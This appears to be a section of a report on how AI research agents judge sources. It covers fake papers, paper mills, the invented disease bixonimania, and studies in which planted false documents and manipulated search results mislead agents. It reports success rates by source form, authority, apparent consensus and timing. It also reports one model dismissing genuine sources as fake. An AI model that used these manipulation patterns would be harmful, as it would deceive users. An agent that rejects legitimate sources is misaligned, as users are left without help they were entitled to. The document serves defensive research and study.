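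How much to trust a report of a change depends on how likely the change was before the report appeared. Suppose a new page always appears when a fact changes, and a false report of a change appears 5% of the time when it hasn't. The new page is then right about 96% of the time if the change had a 53% chance of happening, but only about 38% of the time if it had a 3% chance. So a blog post announcing a new top benchmark score is probably correct, while one announcing a new value for a physical constant probably isn't.

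For most subjects, the agent can pair an established source with a dated search:

1. Read the established source and note when its data end, or when its authors last searched the literature.
2. Search for changes since that date. Name the fact and add words such as "updated", "replaced", "withdrawn" or "correction". The *BlindToChange* results suggest that agents are good at this once the question is explicit.
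3. Open the newer pages. Walters and colleagues found that answering from snippets goes with more outdated answers.
4. Replace the older claim only if the newer page comes from the body responsible or leads to evidence at least as strong. Otherwise, keep the older claim and report the newer one as unconfirmed.
5. Give both dates in the answer.

In the second step, the agent should search once with the search engine's date filter and once without it, then look for dates in the text of the pages. *ForecastGym* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, points out that such filters drop pages without dates, and that a page can keep its original date after someone rewrites it.

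Suppose a user asks whether a guideline recommends semaglutide for a particular group of patients. It does, based on a literature search that ended in March 2025. The agent searches for newer material and finds a large 2026 trial with a less favourable result and several blog posts saying that the recommendation is obsolete. The issuing body's website shows no revision. The agent should report that the guideline still recommends the drug, give the March 2025 date, and cite the trial as later evidence that the guideline does not yet reflect. It can leave out the blog posts.

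## Weak and forged material in academic form

A retraction check misses most fake papers because journals never retract them. *Fake publications in biomedical science* estimates that about 107,800 fake biomedical articles appeared in 2023, 19 times the number of retractions in the field that year. A rule that ranks sources by type would treat nearly all of them as ordinary journal articles.

If research agents trust whatever looks like an academic paper, people have a reason to fake papers, because doing so is an easy way to influence the agents' answers.

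### Five kinds of unreliable material

| Kind | What is wrong with it | Most useful clue |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but weak paper | Real researchers did the work, but the study is too small or badly designed to support the conclusion | The methods section |
| Paper in a predatory journal | The journal takes a fee from authors and does little or no real peer review | The journal is missing from selective indexes |
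| Paper-mill product | A company wrote the paper, often with invented data, and sold places on the author list | Reused images, template sentences, or authors with no history of working together |
| Machine-written paper in an open repository | An author posted a language model's output without checking it | References that do not exist |
| Page dressed up as institutional research | A website imitates a research body, with no real study behind it | No trace of the institution or study elsewhere |

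A weak paper is still evidence, so an agent can cite it and explain its limits. A paper in a predatory journal may be sound, but the agent should treat it like a preprint because probably nobody refereed it. A fabricated study provides no evidence for its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true.

Predatory journals can be very careless about what they publish. In 2013, the journalist John Bohannon submitted deliberately flawed papers to 304 fee-charging journals, and more than half accepted them. In 2020, a journal on one list of suspected predatory publications printed a hoax paper that blamed COVID-19 on a bat-like Pokémon. Many respected open-access journals also charge fees, so a fee alone is not a warning sign.

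Paper mills are harder to avoid because they also get papers into established publishers' journals. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* puts the number of suspected mill papers at more than 400,000 over 20 years. The publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals within two years of buying its competitor Hindawi.

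Estimates of paper mills' share of the literature vary widely. *Fake publications in biomedical science* puts it at 5.8% of biomedical papers in 2023. *Estimating scientific coherence using population-level indicators and research production data* cites 1.5% to 5% for all fields, and *Beyond genuine collaboration* gives 3% to 15% for biomedicine, depending on the specialty and the detection method.

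*Beyond genuine collaboration* also reports that about 0.15% of systematic reviews from 2013 to 2024 directly cite a retracted mill paper. This figure excludes citations to mill papers that no journal has retracted, so the share of reviews citing any mill paper could be higher.

Citation counts are a poor defence against forged papers. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 papers retracted in 2022. Three paper mills had produced more than 90% of them, and over 40% cited one another. A search tool that favours highly cited papers can therefore rank mill papers higher.

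### An invented disease in chatbots' answers

The best-documented case of AI systems repeating fabricated papers involves bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented it in early 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

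In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers came in response to questions about eyelid discolouration that did not mention the disease. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after ruling those out.

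The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* then published an article that cited the fake research and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the disease look more real to language models. Until *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, an academic-first agent could have cited a journal article for a disease that does not exist.

ChatGPT's answers about bixonimania were still inconsistent two years after the experiment began. Futurism reports that one answer to the journal *Nature* called it "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but another a few days later described it as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information.

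The case shows that chatbots repeated fabricated research, but not that they did so because it was in academic form. The first preprint appeared on 26 April 2024, so some of the April answers may have relied only on the blog posts. Nobody ran a comparison with a second invented disease described only in blogs. An invented word also makes the test easy to fail, because a search for it returns only its inventors' pages.

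A laboratory test suggests that obvious warning signs often don't make agents more cautious. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced agents' search results with generated documents. In one version, every document appeared to come from a site on a list of misleading and fake websites, yet several small open-weight agents (3 to 8 billion parameters) still answered confidently. The documents' facts were correct in this version, so the agents' confidence did not necessarily lead to errors, but if a document had been false, they would have needed a reason other than its source to doubt it.

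### What preprint servers have changed

Preprints.org, which hosted the two bixonimania papers, has removed them. In *Preprints in the Age of AI*, its editors describe extra screening introduced since 2024. Other servers have tightened their rules mainly because of machine-written papers:

| Date | Server | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | Preprints.org | Closer checks on authors, disclosure of AI use, and a larger role for the advisory board |
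| October 2025 | arXiv, computer science | Review articles and position papers must pass peer review elsewhere first |
| January 2026 | arXiv | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author. An academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | arXiv | Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year suspension |
| October 2026 | arXiv | Two submissions a month for each author, and three active at once |
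| October 2026 | bioRxiv and medRxiv | Authors must be verifiable people with an affiliation. Staff may decline papers with many invented references |

*Attention Authors* (2025) announced the peer-review requirement, and Gault (2026) describes arXiv's later steps. The bioRxiv and medRxiv rules partly restate existing ones. openRxiv, which runs both servers, says in *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) that it is reaffirming long-standing principles and has not yet seen the flood of submissions that other archives have.

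arXiv has certainly seen one. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Many of these papers are legitimate, since arXiv allows authors to use AI. But Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* cites a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025.

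The monthly cap has not yet had a visible effect on total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) counts 42,000 new papers in October, the first month under the new limit. That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate hardly changed. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the total might have been higher without it.

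arXiv's threshold for suspension is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as invented references or a leftover note from the model (quoted in CERN Courier, 2026). An author who deletes those traces can post the same paper without being suspended. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, points out that detection tools have a short useful life because AI tools and their users adapt.

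None of these rules requires a server to check whether a paper's findings are true, and most papers from before the changes remain online, so an arXiv address is still not a sign of quality. The exception is a computer science review article posted to arXiv since the October 2025 change, which should have passed peer review somewhere. The agent can look for the published version.

### How one false document changes a report

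Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested academic form more directly. They chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a language model write documents supporting it. The documents for each conclusion included a paper, a news article, a blog post and a social media post, attributed to institutions with high, medium or low authority. The team kept only the documents that five models with web search all identified as misleading. They added the remaining 5,933 to the agents' search results without publishing them on the web.

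Researchers ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No reports were misled without a false document. When the researchers added a single false document, styled as a paper from a high-authority institution, an average of 54.7% of reports were misled.

The next table gives the results with three false documents per task. Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, supplying the documents as local files while it searched the web normally.

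| Form and authority of the false documents | Misled reports, open-source agents | Misled reports, Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog post, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |
| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |

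Papers misled the agents most often, although the agents had no instruction to prefer academic sources. Such an instruction could make this worse, but the team did not test one. Papers may also contain more detail than social media posts, which could explain part of the gap. The forum post was also the least persuasive source in *DRNoise*.

The timing of the false documents mattered even more. They misled 40.5% of reports when they appeared before the research began, 44.2% when partway through, and 85.5% when just before the agent wrote its conclusions. An agent that finds a false document early has more chances to find evidence against it. Builders could therefore require another search whenever an agent adds an important source late in its work.

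The three models that ran the agents were among the five that had identified every document as misleading. They could recognise the documents when asked to check them, but often didn't during a long task.

Asking for checks during the task helped only partly. Without a defence, DeerFlow endorsed the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Telling it to treat information as unverified until other evidence supported it reduced this to between 37% and 57%. When a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, the range was 20% to 58%, and with both defences it was 15% to 62%. The second agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false documents again and accept them as confirmation.

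### When several sources seem to agree

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined manipulated search results that promote a product or service. Its test, SearchGEO, gave 13 models 308 cases each, covering health, finance, law and consumer technology. In 44 cases the results were genuine. In the rest, an attack succeeded if the model recommended what the manipulated results promoted. The overall success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

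| What the manipulated results imitated | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| An authoritative institution | 14.2% |
| Agreement among several separate sources | 24.8% |
| Both, with the sources citing one another | 37.2% |

Purely technical tricks succeeded in less than 3% of cases on average. The models were much more vulnerable to false evidence than to hidden content.

In a follow-up test on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of apparent agreement rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeated copies of a single institutional source made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the manipulated results in the list. But in the models Schuster and colleagues tested, repetition had a much larger effect than the number of sources. Zhu and colleagues found that going from one false document to five raised the average for the open-source agents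 only from 54.7% to 58.3%, while Gemini Deep Research went from 27% with one to 54% with three. Because these results differ, builders will have to test the effects on their own agents.

Chen and colleagues also tried a defensive prompt that told models to scrutinise and compare sources. It reduced the success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. A weakness of comparing sources is that the agent may compare one manipulated page with another.

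An agent can also be too suspicious and reject genuine sources. The team gave models genuine search results and asked for help with add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every attack in the main test, dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 10 usefully, but when the results were manipulated, it recommended an invented add-on every time. Claude made no false rejections in 11 checks on other products, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. Still, a test of an agent's defences should include genuine sources and count how many the agent rejects.

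SearchGEO doesn't measure how often manipulation succeeds in ordinary use, because the team assumed the pages would reach the search results. It also tested recommendations, not research findings. The attackers in its scenario had no access to real government or university sites, so an agent that checked whether an institution's web address was genuine could have caught many of the forgeries.

### Why independence matters

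An agent can weigh conflicting sources by multiplying odds:

odds that a claim is true = starting odds × strength of each source

A source's strength is how many times more likely its evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a paper favours a claim 9 to 1, and three web pages each count 2 to 1 against it. The pages' combined strength is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1 against, if they are independent, but only 2 to 1 against if they are copies of one page.

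| Evidence against the paper | Odds for the claim | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three copies of one page | 9 to 2 | 82% |
| Three independent pages | 9 to 8 | 53% |
| Four independent pages | 9 to 16 | 36% |

An agent that mistakes three copies of one page for three independent pages will treat a claim that is 82% likely as almost a coin toss. Pages that someone fabricated to attack the claim leave its probability at 90%, however many there are, because that person would have made them whether or not the claim was true.

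Papers that share a dataset are not independent either, so the agent should check whether each source has its own data or observations.

The paper's 9 to 1 also assumes that the paper is genuine. Suppose a genuine paper would support the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, while a fake would support it either way. If f is the chance that the paper is fake, then:

strength = [0.9(1 − f) + f] ÷ [0.1(1 − f) + f]

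If f is 5.8%, the estimate for biomedicine in 2023, the paper's strength falls from 9 to about 6. If the paper is as likely to be fake as genuine, its strength is only 1.7, less than one independent web page in the example. A few checks on an important paper can therefore change the answer more than finding another web page.

### Checking a suspect paper

An agent can't investigate every paper it reads. It should check a paper when an important claim depends on it, especially if the result is surprising or the journal is unfamiliar. The costs in this table are rough estimates:

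| Check | How to do it | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Follow the DOI and confirm that the journal's own site lists the paper | One or two page visits | Mill papers in real journals, and fakes on real preprint servers |
| Index status | Look for the journal in a selective index, such as MEDLINE or the Directory of Open Access Journals | One lookup | Bad papers in indexed journals. It also wrongly casts doubt on preprints and new journals |
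| Authors | Find the main authors on their institutions' sites and look at their earlier work | Several searches | Real researchers who bought a place on the paper. Newcomers can look suspicious |
| Data | Open the dataset and compare it with the reported sample and results | Minutes to hours, sometimes with a specialist | Realistic invented data. Some honest researchers can't share theirs |
| Independent replication | Look for the same result from another team with its own data | Several searches, or a new study if there is none | Recent true findings that nobody has repeated |

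A PubMed listing is not enough for the index check, because PubMed also includes papers from journals that MEDLINE has not selected. For checking authors, *Beyond genuine collaboration* reports that people linked to paper mills have co-authors who have unusually rarely worked with one another. An agent would need a citation database to detect this.

Drawing on their experience as editors at *PLOS Medicine*, Lumbard and Routledge (2025) argue in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools* that shared data can expose inconsistencies and implausible patterns. But *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* warns that paper mills now use open datasets to fabricate articles, and that AI can generate data that meets the expected statistical standards. Data that contradicts the paper is a strong warning, but matching data is weaker evidence that anyone did the study.

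Software can also run a quick check of the paper's references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a published surgery paper in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. Invented references often have identifiers that belong to unrelated papers, so the software has to compare titles and authors as well as test the link. Most papers will pass, though The Next Web reports a study in which the share with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

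The bixonimania preprints would have passed the publisher check, since they were on a real server and had working DOIs. The author check would have exposed them, because the lead author's university and its city do not exist. The *Cureus* article was harder to catch because it came from a real journal and cited a preprint that was online. An agent would have had to read that preprint to find the problem.

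Checks for fake papers also flag genuine ones. Suppose 58 of every 1,000 papers are fake, and the checks catch 80% of the fakes but wrongly flag 10% of the genuine papers. They will flag about 46 fakes and 94 genuine papers, so only a third of the flagged papers are fake. When a paper is flagged, the agent should therefore look for better support and, if it finds none, tell the user which check the paper failed. It should not call the paper fraudulent. A paper that passes may still be weak, so the agent also has to read the methods.
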